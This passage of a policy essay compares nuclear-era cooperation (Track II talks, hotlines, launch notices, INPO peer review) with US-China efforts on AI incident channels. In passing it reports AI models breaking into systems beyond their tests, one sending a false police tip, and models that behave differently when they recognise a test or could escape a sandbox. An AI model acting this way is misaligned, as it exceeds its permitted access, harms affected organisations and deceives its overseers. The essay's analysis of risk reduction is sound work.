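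The exchange with China's weapons scientists ended after the Cox report, but civilian cooperation continued. When Hecker raised nuclear terrorism in 2004, his Chinese colleagues told him it wasn't a problem in China, and it took several visits and workshops to change their minds. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, the two countries improved protection at 11 facilities that held radioactive material and removed thousands of radiation sources from 13 sites.

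Hecker gives two answers on whether the better habits reached China's weapons complex. He first says the Americans aren't sure, because they had lost direct contact with it. Later he says he believes security improved greatly at all Chinese nuclear sites, since the weapons scientists could learn from the civilian institute. The first answer is better supported, because no American could check.

Hecker moved to Stanford University in 2005 and continued the talks there. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes a programme that ran from 2014 until the pandemic stopped it in early 2020. It started with ways to detect smuggled nuclear material and respond to "dirty bombs", which scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. In 2016 it moved to exercises in which younger specialists from both countries worked through an imagined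 attack, and in 2018 to discussions of North Korea. To avoid leaks, the organisers discussed what the threats were and what a security system would have to do, and left each country to build its own. They reasoned that China could by then build whatever it thought essential.

Brandt and Hecker credit the programme with new options for future cooperation and many professional relationships, which are results of the second step. Hecker's experience with North Korea suggests how much can go wrong after that. He visited the country seven times, saw its nuclear sites, and briefed every American administration from George W. Bush's to Joe Biden's. Few private experts have had better access to decision-makers, but by his own account, his assessments had little effect on American policy.

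Brad Roberts of Livermore reached a similar verdict in 2020, when he reviewed several series of Track 1.5 nuclear talks with China. According to Hecker's summary, Roberts found that the talks had improved each side's understanding of the other's doctrines and fears, but had produced no lasting change in policy and had done little to reduce mistrust.

### When rivals keep cooperating

Some subjects suit cooperation better than others. McDonnell (2023), in *Working with the Adversary*, a study for the American research organisation CNA, finds that nuclear cooperation between great powers is more likely to develop and last when neither side thinks the other will gain an advantage from it, leaders are willing to give up easy short-term benefits for ones that are years away, and cheating is hard to hide.

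McDonnell drew these conditions from three early Cold War cases. In July 1955 President Eisenhower proposed that each superpower let the other photograph it from the air, and Moscow refused within two weeks. A pause in nuclear testing lasted from 1958 until the Soviet Union resumed in 1961, amid doubts about whether anyone could verify a permanent ban. From 1964 to 1966 the two governments settled how far NATO allies could share American nuclear weapons, which opened the way to the Nonproliferation Treaty. Three official negotiations are weak evidence for a general rule, and weaker still for a rule about private talks. But the conditions fit the cases above. Locking up radiation sources before the Olympics gave neither country an advantage, and the 1988 experiment was a way to make cheating harder to hide.

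Three features of frontier AI make private talks between rival experts less likely to change anything. A few months' lead matters to developers and governments, so almost any technical exchange could look like helping a rival. Companies plan around the next release. Outsiders can't tell from a published safety policy whether a company follows it. Talks have the best chance on subjects where these problems are smallest, such as keeping AI-assisted weapons from terrorists, a goal that rival governments share.

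McDonnell also offers tactical advice, some of which suits private experts well: involve few countries, don't negotiate in public, and define the key terms.

### Private talks about AI

Researchers from leading American developers met Chinese experts in private before their governments held any official talks on AI. In July and October 2023, scientists and policy specialists from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere went to Geneva to meet a Chinese group that included people from Tsinghua University. The Financial Times revealed the meetings in January 2024, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies*. The newsletter Ben's Bites, summarising the same Financial Times report, adds that the American, British and Chinese governments knew about the meetings and that the Shaikh Group, which mediates in regions of conflict,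 arranged them.

ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Google DeepMind did not attend, though Google DeepMind received a briefing. The American visitors could have argued for a new test or a stricter rule back home, but the Chinese side seems to have had no one who could do this at a big developer. No company appears to have attributed a change in its practice to these meetings.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are more public. Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua, Yoshua Bengio of Montreal and Stuart Russell of Berkeley started them in October 2023. The second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, produced the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, which listed things no AI system should do, such as copying or improving itself without human approval. The fifth meeting was in London in 2026. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS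 London Declaration* (2026) reports that the signatories warned that people with minimal technical skill would gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year, and that biological misuse would soon follow. They asked governments to protect critical infrastructure, strengthen the safeguards on frontier models and get better at testing them.

After the scientists in Beijing set out their red lines, both the Fudan University team and the Shanghai AI Laboratory used the term in their tests of models. But the Seoul commitments of May 2024 also called for limits set in advance, and "red line" is an old phrase in diplomacy. The scientists may have influenced the later work, or they may only have said early what many people were about to say.

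Their direct influence on developers is probably weak. *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a page from the research organisation FAR.AI, shows signatories including Yao, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who all hold university posts and cannot delay a launch at DeepSeek or OpenAI. They may have more influence on governments, particularly in China. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai reports that Hinton discussed AI safety privately with Chinese officials. At the same conference, Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Communist Party's Politburo on AI that April, warned that self-improving systems could escape control.

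A year later Xi Jinping called for measures to "forestall loss of control" over AI, in a speech that MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes. This sequence, in which a few scientists reach the country's leadership and the leader then speaks, fits Evangelista's argument about the Soviet Union. But Zheng is Chinese and needed no foreign dialogue to reach the Politburo. The hacking skill of Anthropic's Mythos model, which alarmed both governments in April 2026, might also have been enough to prompt the speech by itself.

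By 2026 there were many such talks. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety* cites Concordia AI's count of 12 Track II dialogues on AI between China and the West. One of the longest-running is between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). According to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), it has held 14 rounds since October 2019, and it is the AI dialogue most likely to have influenced two presidents.

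### Who deserves credit for the nuclear statement

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and, according to the White House, "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*, Reuters). Two months later, at a Brookings (2025) event about its dialogue with Tsinghua, the host said the two teams had already agreed on the aim of keeping humans in control of nuclear launches and were proud that the presidents had endorsed it. The teams had also published a shared glossary of AI terms in August 2024, the kind of groundwork McDonnell recommends.

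So the experts agreed before the presidents did, but American officials had held the same view for years. Shanahan's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) notes that the United States, Britain and France promised in a 2022 United Nations paper to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions, though the paper didn't mention AI. In 2021, the National Security Commission on AI had urged Washington to seek the same promise from Russia and China. A China specialist interviewed for Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) said that by November 2023 the White House wanted to discuss the subject with Beijing. Another expert told the site that "even the craziest dictator" could probably agree to keep humans in control.

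So the Brookings team can't have given Washington the idea in 2024. If the dialogue made a difference, it was probably in Beijing, where Tsinghua's experts could plausibly have told officials that China would give up little by accepting the principle and that the Americans meant it. A Chinese official's memoir or an internal memo citing the dialogue would be good evidence of this, but so far the main testimony comes from the organisers.

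The first official US-China talks on AI, in May 2024, are also evidence against a large role for private talks. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams had been meeting for more than four years, and in Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, published the month before, they promised to support both governments. But according to the Carnegie Endowment, the United States sent technical experts ready to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign-policy specialists who wanted export controls lifted. Ryan Hass of Brookings, who also takes part in the private dialogue, called the official meeting "shambolic". If the private talks had been preparing the two governments well, they would probably have at least agreed on an agenda.

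It is less clear what the statement changed. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* acknowledges that it wasn't a formal agreement. Shanahan, a retired American general, saw no evidence in 2025 that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its launch decisions, so the presidents had promised not to do something that neither seemed to be planning. Shanahan worries more about AI in the sensors, intelligence reports and conventional weapons around the nuclear system, where it could mislead leaders who don't know it is there. The US Air Force alone has over 100 systems for nuclear command and communications, and many others feed into them. A president could keep the promise made in Lima by making every decision personally and still act on a false warning from software.

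The promise may still calm each side's fears about the other, as the National Security Commission hoped in 2021. It meets McDonnell's first two conditions, since neither country gains an advantage or gives up much, but it fails the third because nobody outside can check it.

### What else passes across the table

Both sides used the exchanges between nuclear scientists to gather intelligence, usually openly. When Harold Agnew visited the Chinese test site at Lop Nur, he told his hosts he was interested in geology and took home pieces of rock. Los Alamos wanted to use them to find out how well the ground there carried shock waves, the same unknown that had caused trouble in Kazakhstan. Three of the five Americans who visited the site in 1990 worked in intelligence analysis. Hecker thinks the Chinese visitors were learning how a great weapons laboratory runs, and that this was worth more to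 them than any particular secret. China later rebuilt its own weapons academy along similar lines.

Friendly hosts can also withhold information. In October 1994 Hecker and four colleagues spent a week with China's weapons scientists, who talked candidly about subjects as sensitive as the Tiananmen Square protests. That week, without Hecker's knowledge, the academy they were visiting carried out a nuclear test for a new generation of warheads.

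Talks can also become a substitute for action. A government that doesn't want to restrain its developers can point to a dialogue as proof that it takes the risk seriously, and the participants may go along with this because they want to be invited back. Roberts found that years of nuclear talks produced no lasting policy change, which makes this a real concern. The best test is whether the talks displace anything. The nuclear-security meeting that NTI helped to host near Beijing in July 2026 displaced nothing, because official talks had already stopped. The experts there compared ways to regulate small new reactors and to detect intruders at nuclear sites with AI.

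Some former American officials think dialogue on AI is worth having if only for what it reveals about Beijing, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Jeannette Chu, a former export-control attaché at the American embassy in Beijing, said it is "how we get visibility into where China is going". She and the others were discussing official talks, but private experts can often ask blunter questions.

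Chu treats the chance to spy as a reason to hold the talks, since she also mentioned learning about China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. Any Chinese official who reads this has a reason to send people who know very little. Each side would learn the most if engineers attended, but they are the people both governments and their employers most want to keep at home. The Chinese side would also learn about American work, and an American laboratory would give away more than it gained as long as it leads.

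One way around this is to choose subjects that matter to engineers but reveal little about how to build a better model. At a Brookings discussion in October 2026, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested technical exchanges on how to test a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test, and on how to build a sandbox (a sealed environment for testing) that a model can't escape (China Daily, *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue*, 2026). Engineers in both countries have their own reasons to listen after OpenAI's and Anthropic's accidents and MiniMax's test results.

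Kyle Chan of Brookings stressed at the same event that such exchanges need a "green light from the top in China", which is why he wanted official talks alongside the private ones. Chinese experts who have that approval can take an idea home to people who expect to hear from them, but they are also less free to say anything their government hasn't approved.

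## Hotlines and warnings of accidents

Private experts may take months to bring an idea back to their own countries. A government that finds a rival's AI agents inside its computers has to decide much sooner whether it is under attack. If the break-in was an accident, the rival could prevent a dangerous response by quickly admitting it.

Such a warning has to pass through five steps. Someone detects the accident and judges it serious enough to report. The message reaches a person on duty, who believes it. Then someone with authority acts on it. Suppose that each step works nine times in ten, and that the failures are independent. (The figure is invented.) The chance that all five work is:

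0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

Making delivery perfect, which is the most that a hotline can do, raises this only to about 0.66.

### The hotline and the duty to warn

The obvious weakness in communication between Washington and Moscow during the Cuban missile crisis was slow delivery. Washington took almost 12 hours to receive and decode a long message from Khrushchev on 26 October 1962. Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, later recalled handing his coded telegrams to a Western Union messenger who came by bicycle. By the end of the crisis, Khrushchev was sending replies over Moscow radio because it was faster.

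The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a direct link in June 1963 and opened it that August. It was a set of teleprinters, though people call it the red telephone. Each side typed in its own language and left the other to translate, which avoided the risk of an interpreter making a mistake in a tense conversation. Operators sent test messages every hour, so each side knew that someone was on duty at the other end.

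The link proved useful in June 1967, during the Six-Day War. Israeli forces attacked an American spy ship, the *Liberty*, in what Israel called a mistake, and the United States sent carrier aircraft towards the ship. The crews of nearby Soviet warships might have thought the Americans were joining the war. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Premier Kosygin why the planes were flying, and Kosygin passed the message on to Egypt. Detection was easy in this case because the Americans knew where they had sent their planes.

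The hotline let a government send a warning but didn't require it to. The United States and the Soviet Union added duties in September 1971, in an agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war. Each promised to tell the other immediately about any accidental or unauthorised incident that might set off a nuclear weapon, and to try to make the weapon harmless. Each also promised to report unidentified objects on its missile-warning systems. But these duties applied only if the event could create a risk of nuclear war, and the country that might be embarrassed by reporting it decided whether it could.

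That made it easy for a government not to report an accident. In November 1979, when training data appeared on American screens as a Soviet attack, Leonid Brezhnev apparently learned about it from the press. He complained to President Carter that the incident was "fraught with a tremendous danger". American officers had recognised the mistake within minutes, so the American government could argue that it had nothing to report because there had been no risk of war.

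### Rules for ships and missiles

Other agreements left less to judgement. In the 1960s American and Soviet warships routinely harassed one another, and in May 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet ships on two consecutive days. The Incidents at Sea agreement of May 1972 required captains to keep clear of the other navy's formations, to signal their manoeuvres, and not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at its ships. Delegations from the two navies met every year to go through complaints.

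Sean Lynn-Jones, who studied the agreement in the 1980s, reported that serious incidents fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 in the year to mid-1983. The agreement probably explains only part of the drop, because relations between the superpowers had improved by 1972 and Soviet captains were becoming more experienced. The two fleets also broke the rules at times, training weapons on each other in the Mediterranean during the 1973 Arab-Israeli war. But the yearly meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when much other contact stopped, which suggests that both navies found them useful.

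A captain who broke the rules could expect the other navy to bring photographs to the next meeting. This worked only for behaviour both sides could see. The agreement left out submerged submarines, which both navies wanted to keep hidden, and in March 1984 a Soviet submarine collided with the American aircraft carrier *Kitty Hawk*.

In September 1987 the two governments agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres in Washington and Moscow. Staff at the centres would exchange routine notices around the clock, leaving the hotline for leaders in a crisis. A May 1988 agreement required each country to notify the other through the centres at least 24 hours before launching any intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, giving the date, the launch area and where the missile would land.

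The launch notice was the best-designed warning of the period. Every launch had to be reported, so nobody had to judge whether one was serious. The other side could check each notice against its own satellites and radars, so each accurate notice gave it more reason to believe the next. Exchanging notices also kept the staff in practice. Under New START, a later arms treaty, the two countries exchanged about 25,000 notices between 2011 and early 2023.

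In 2013, Washington and Moscow agreed to use the centres for warnings about dangerous activity on their computer networks as well. The best-known use came in October 2016, when the Obama administration sent a message telling Russia to stop interfering in the American election. That message was a complaint about deliberate acts, and there is little public evidence that either country has ever used the channel to admit an accident.

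### Warnings that failed

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He doubted that a real attack would begin with so few missiles, and he didn't fully trust the new system. He was right. The satellites had registered sunlight reflecting off clouds as rocket flames.

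No agreement could have helped Petrov much. The Americans had launched nothing and didn't know about the alarm, so they couldn't warn Moscow about it. The promise to report unidentified objects arguably applied to the Soviet side, but Petrov had only minutes. Asking Washington whether it had launched a nuclear attack would also have told him little, because the Americans would have said no whether or not they had.

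In January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia and other countries weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the Russian radar crews, who saw something that looked like a missile from an American submarine. The alarm went up to President Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase, the device for authorising a launch, for the first time. Some specialists think that later accounts exaggerate the danger. Norway had done what it was supposed to do, but the warning failed because of how one ministry passed messages to another.

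American and Russian officers sitting in the same room could have cleared up a mistake like that in seconds. The two countries tried this around New Year 2000, when governments feared that computers would misread the date and produce false warnings. Russian officers spent several weeks at an American base in Colorado, watching missile-warning data with their hosts. In June 2000 the two presidents agreed to open a permanent joint centre in Moscow, but it never opened. Officials argued over taxes and over who would pay for any damage, and then relations got worse.

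China's record is more discouraging, because the equipment worked but Chinese officials wouldn't answer. In May 1999 American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) recalls that American officials said they had attacked the wrong building, but couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts to explain. The two presidents had had a direct telephone line since 1998, but Jiang Zemin didn't take President Clinton's call for about a week. Many Chinese people never accepted that the bombing was a mistake. In February 2023 China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart, hours after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

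This silence may have an innocent explanation, as Chinese officials often can't speak to foreigners until their leaders have agreed on a position. It would still be a serious problem in an AI accident, when a warning could be useful only in the first few hours.

### From New York to the Washington summit

On 20 September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). China's state news agency, Xinhua, mentioned only that they had discussed AI issues. Bessent did not explain how the mechanism would work.

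Sun Chenghao, a researcher at the Tsinghua centre that runs the unofficial dialogue with Brookings, told Lim and Kok that a channel for warning of AI accidents requires China and the United States to recognise a shared vulnerability, but not to trust each other first. Warnings can largely be delivered without trust, but a recipient who doesn't trust the sender may not believe them. Sun said the channel would also need named contacts, an agreed way to classify incidents, and emergency procedures.

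Three days later, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a more ambitious plan to the United Nations Security Council, which Roytburg (2026) describes in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. Countries would first make small agreements that everyone could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then build ways to verify one another's promises, and after that a global alert system. Sam Altman of OpenAI also asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents.

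The case for a global system is that accidents can affect countries other than the United States and China. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) mentions that an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service in June, during training and testing. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. A channel between Washington and Beijing would not have helped Australia. But a useful alert may describe a weakness that nobody has repaired yet, and sending it to every government would inform some that want to exploit it.

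President Trump had already rejected global rules for AI, telling the UN General Assembly that week that the United States opposed any "globalist scheme" to control it. On 24 September, before his summit with Xi Jinping, he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Justice Department. A few hours later, Xi stood next to him and said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

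The two leaders disagreed less about the channel than these remarks suggest. Trump could consistently support a hotline and reject global rules, because a country can report accidents without accepting limits on what its companies build. Xi's language also served China's interests. Roytburg notes that China had launched its own international AI organisation in July, with 29 member countries, and was pressing the United States to loosen its chip controls.

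The governments published separate accounts of what they had agreed. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) came out late on 25 September, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) followed the next day. Their passages on AI differ slightly, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from the news site ChinaTechNews, sets them side by side.

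| | White House | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Have the talks been set up? | The countries "established" them | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of them |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| What the channel is for | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new name for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced that both sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese government kept writing "AI". The wording probably makes no practical difference, but most people use "superintelligence" for a system far beyond human ability, so an official who preferred not to report an ordinary model's accident could argue that the term didn't cover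 it.

Both governments said only that they had agreed to establish the channel. Berkowitz points out that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what either side would tell the other. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Although the summit had produced no major breakthrough, analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) thought such steps mattered because working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

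### What the leaders settled in Shenzhen

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the plan in a speech in New York on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them. He also said the countries had agreed on a direct channel for serious incidents.

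According to EconoTimes, each government would report incidents involving its own models. That puts the duty on the country most likely to know the cause, which also has the most reason to keep quiet. A week after the speech, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident, or what the recipient should do after an alert. The Chinese summary of the September agreement didn't mention the work on testing that Bessent described.

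Trump and Xi had a friendly meeting of about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told Xi that as long as the two of them were in charge, "we are never going to have a problem" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). An accident channel has to work even when the leaders are on bad terms or after one of them has left office.

The clearest result concerned weapons. Bessent announced the next day that the leaders had agreed that AI shouldn't be "autonomous for major military actions", according to a Reuters report on AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) doesn't mention a military agreement.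 It reports that Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. More than a week later, neither side had explained how the military understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

Some reports went further and described an agreement on basic limits for AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) attributes this to Trump's interview with NBC, in which he apparently also said that the two leaders hadn't defined the minimum. The article is a financial news site's version of one leader's remarks, and no such agreement appears in Xinhua's account of the meeting or in Bessent's comments the next day. It is therefore safer to treat the agreement as Trump's claim than as something the two countries settled.

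Neither account mentions progress on the incident channel or a separate session of the AI dialogue, which both governments had promised for November, so it is unclear whether the session took place. Judging by what the two governments had made public by early December, they had promised the channel but not yet set it up. The leaders expected to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### Why AI accidents are harder to report

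Both superpowers' satellites could detect the heat of a missile launch within a minute or so, and it was clear which country the missile came from. AI accidents lack both this quick detection and this clear origin, which affects every step of a warning.

Chernobyl is a closer comparison for detection. The Soviet reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the government did not warn neighbouring countries. Two days later, radiation set off an alarm at a nuclear plant in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres away. Soviet officials at first told Swedish diplomats that they knew of no accident, then admitted it that evening. That September, countries agreed on a convention that requires governments to warn any state that a radioactive release might affect. Sweden detected the accident because radiation drifts and instruments can measure it, but an AI agent that breaks into a computer may leave no sign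 that its victim notices.

Even the developer may not notice an accident for days or months, as with OpenAI's break-in and the false police tip from Anthropic's model. Better monitoring inside the companies would shorten these delays, so a country that wants timely warnings from a rival depends on what the rival's engineers record and how often they check it. Both countries would have incidents to report. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) lists Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Google's Gemini among the models that had gone outside the limits of their tests by September.

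A company that finds an accident has to decide whether to tell its government. It risks lawsuits, new rules and lost customers if it does, and its lawyers will probably advise it to finish investigating first. California's 2025 law on frontier AI gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Its definition of losing control of a model requires a death or injury, so it might not cover a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. Chinese rules that took effect in November 2025 give many network operators four hours to report a serious cybersecurity incident, but they deal mainly with an operator's own network and may not cover damage that its AI agents do elsewhere.

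Washington and Beijing could remove most of this judgement by borrowing from the 1988 launch agreement and requiring a notice whenever a developer finds that its model has entered a computer in the other country without permission, however small the damage. The number of notices would probably be manageable, given how few severe cases Anthropic found when it searched its records. But the rule would have to apply to companies as well as governments, and Lim and Kok say private-sector involvement is missing from the plan. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, told them that companies on both sides would keep pressing for an advantage.

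Notices of accidental intrusions would also raise a problem that missile notices never had, because the United States and China deliberately break into each other's computers all the time. If they reported every accidental intrusion, each could reasonably assume that any intrusion without a notice was deliberate. Intelligence agencies would dislike that, and they might want to use the channel to pass off a discovered operation as an accident.

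After a company tells its government, officials still have to find the right person in the other country. Bessent and He are economic officials who also negotiate tariffs, and a message sent to their offices overnight might not be read until morning. The United States already has people on duty around the clock at the State Department's risk reduction centre, who would be an obvious choice to handle these messages. The Norwegian rocket incident suggests that contact between governments is not enough, because the alert must also reach whoever is defending the affected computers, which could be a hospital or a small software company that has never heard of the channel.

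How far the recipient should believe a message depends on whether an attacker would have sent the same one. Let a be the recipient's estimate, before any message arrives, of the chance that the break-in was an accident. Let b be the chance that a deliberate attacker would claim it was one. If the rival always reports real accidents, then after such a message the chance that the break-in was an accident is:

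P = a / (a + (1 − a)b)

Suppose, again using invented figures, that the victim's initial estimate that the break-in was an accident (a) is 50%. If the victim has already discovered the break-in and blamed the rival, a guilty rival has a strong reason to claim it was an accident. If the chance that it would do so (b) is 80%, the message raises the estimate only to about 56%. A guilty rival that is still hidden would rarely announce itself, so b might be 2%, and the message would then raise the estimate to 98%. A warning is therefore much more convincing if it arrives before the victim notices the break-in. OpenAI's warning would have come too late for this in July, because Hugging Face had already announced the break-in.

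Open-weight models make denials even harder to believe. If a copy of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 attacks an American bank, the person running it could be anywhere, and Zhipu and the Chinese government might not know who it is. A Chinese official could truthfully deny responsibility but be unable to prove that the denial was true. Missiles are different because a stranger in a third country can't download and fire one.

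Acting on a missile warning mostly means waiting and not retaliating, but after an AI accident, the victim has to shut the agents out, change passwords and repair whatever let them in. To do that, it needs technical details that the developer may consider secret, such as which accounts the agents used. The victim also needs tools. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the Security Council that safeguards on closed American models had blocked his team's requests for help in responding to OpenAI's agents. According to Roytburg, the team fought off the attack with an open model from China.

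## Competitors that inspect each other

Nuclear power companies warn one another about accidents, and they also send engineers into one another's plants to look for bad habits before anything goes wrong. Some leading AI developers have tested one another's models and are planning a joint standards body, but none appears to have let a competitor's staff watch its engineers at work.

### What Three Mile Island taught the operators

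On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water drained out of the reactor. The crew misread their instruments, thought the reactor held too much water, and cut back the emergency pumps. About half of the core melted. Little radiation escaped, but regulators temporarily closed other reactors of the same make and stopped issuing new licences for about a year.

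The same kind of valve had stuck open 18 months earlier at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer. The crew there also cut back the emergency water, but they noticed the open valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at the manufacturer urged his company to warn its other customers, but no warning reached the crew at Three Mile Island.

Until then, the owners of well-run plants could treat another company's mistakes as that company's business. Now they feared that one more accident would close every reactor in the country. In December 1979 they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in Atlanta, and every American company with a nuclear plant joined. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about it *Hostages of Each Other*.

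### How INPO works

INPO's teams have about 20 people, including engineers and supervisors on loan from other companies. They visit each plant roughly every two years and spend about two weeks watching crews handle simulated emergencies, repair equipment and hand over between shifts. Someone who has worked in a similar control room knows which steps people are tempted to skip, and a whole staff can't easily stay on its best behaviour for two weeks. The visitors also take good ideas home, so tacit knowledge spreads in both directions.

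INPO grades each plant from 1, the best, to 5, and shows the grades to the industry's chief executives but not to the public. Rees describes a closed annual meeting at which the head of INPO showed the executives the latest grades, company by company. An executive could ignore a long technical report much more easily than having the worst grade in front of his peers.

Secrecy makes it easier for plant staff to admit mistakes, and INPO has defended it. In the 1980s a public-interest group tried to obtain safety reports that INPO had voluntarily given to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC keep them confidential. The drawback of secrecy is that people who live near a badly run plant can't find out its grade.

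The companies also face financial pressure. They own a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires INPO membership and considers the grades when it sets premiums. The federal Price-Anderson Act also requires them to help pay for one another's accidents. If the damage exceeds the plant's own insurance, every operator can owe more than $150 million for each of its reactors. A company with ten reactors could therefore owe over $1.5 billion for an accident at another company's plant.

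Even so, peer pressure failed for years at Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant. INPO repeatedly criticised how the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, ran it, but little changed. In March 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company a scathing assessment of its management, and in early 1988 its two top executives left. Rees concludes that INPO depended on the NRC. Executives listened to their peers partly because they knew the NRC would step in if they didn't.

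### Soviet and Western operators

The Chernobyl accident of April 1986 also had a precedent. In 1983, engineers had observed at a similar plant in Lithuania that pushing in the control rods to shut down the reactor could, under some conditions, briefly increase its power. The crew at Chernobyl didn't know how dangerous this could be.

Chernobyl turned voters against nuclear power in Western countries too, even though operators there had no reactors of that design. Italy, for example, closed its plants after Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum. Western governments had spent years in a nuclear standoff with the Soviet Union, but Walter Marshall, who ran the electricity company for England and Wales, led an effort to bring the world's operators together. In May 1989 they founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow.

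WANO began mostly with exchange visits, in which Soviet and Western engineers toured each other's plants. It held its first trial peer reviews in the early 1990s. The reviews were voluntary, and it took until about 2009 for every member's plant to have had at least one. American, Russian and Chinese operators all belong to WANO, and they have stayed members through some very bad periods in relations between their governments.

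Several things made these inspections easier. The association dealt with civilian power stations, so nobody had to show nuclear weapons to foreigners. A British company couldn't use what it learned at a Soviet plant to win customers in Kiev. The visitors were also interested in how people followed procedures, reported faults and trained new staff, which they could discuss even when their reactors were quite different.

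### Whether peer review made plants safer

American nuclear plants improved greatly after 1979. The typical reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and almost none by the late 1990s. Plants produced less than 60% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and about 90% by the early 2000s.

It's hard to say how much of this INPO caused. Every company joined, so there are no non-members to compare them with. In the same years, the NRC tightened its rules and put more inspectors at plants, crews gained experience, and owners had their own financial reasons to avoid shutdowns. The figures also mainly measure reliability, and a plant can run smoothly for years while a serious danger grows.

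In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse, the nuclear plant where an earlier stuck valve could have alerted Three Mile Island's operators to the danger, found that leaking acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel on top of the reactor. Only a lining less than a centimetre thick was left to hold in the pressure. Neither INPO's visitors nor the NRC's inspectors had caught the damage.

The chemical industry offers a better comparison because some companies stayed out of its safety scheme. After a leak at an American-owned plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, American chemical companies adopted a set of safety and environmental principles called Responsible Care. In a 2000 paper, Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members with non-members and found that members were improving more slowly. The scheme had no outside inspections at the time and hardly any way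 to punish a company that ignored it. This suggests that a shared fright and a set of principles are not enough, though it doesn't prove that inspections made the difference in nuclear power.

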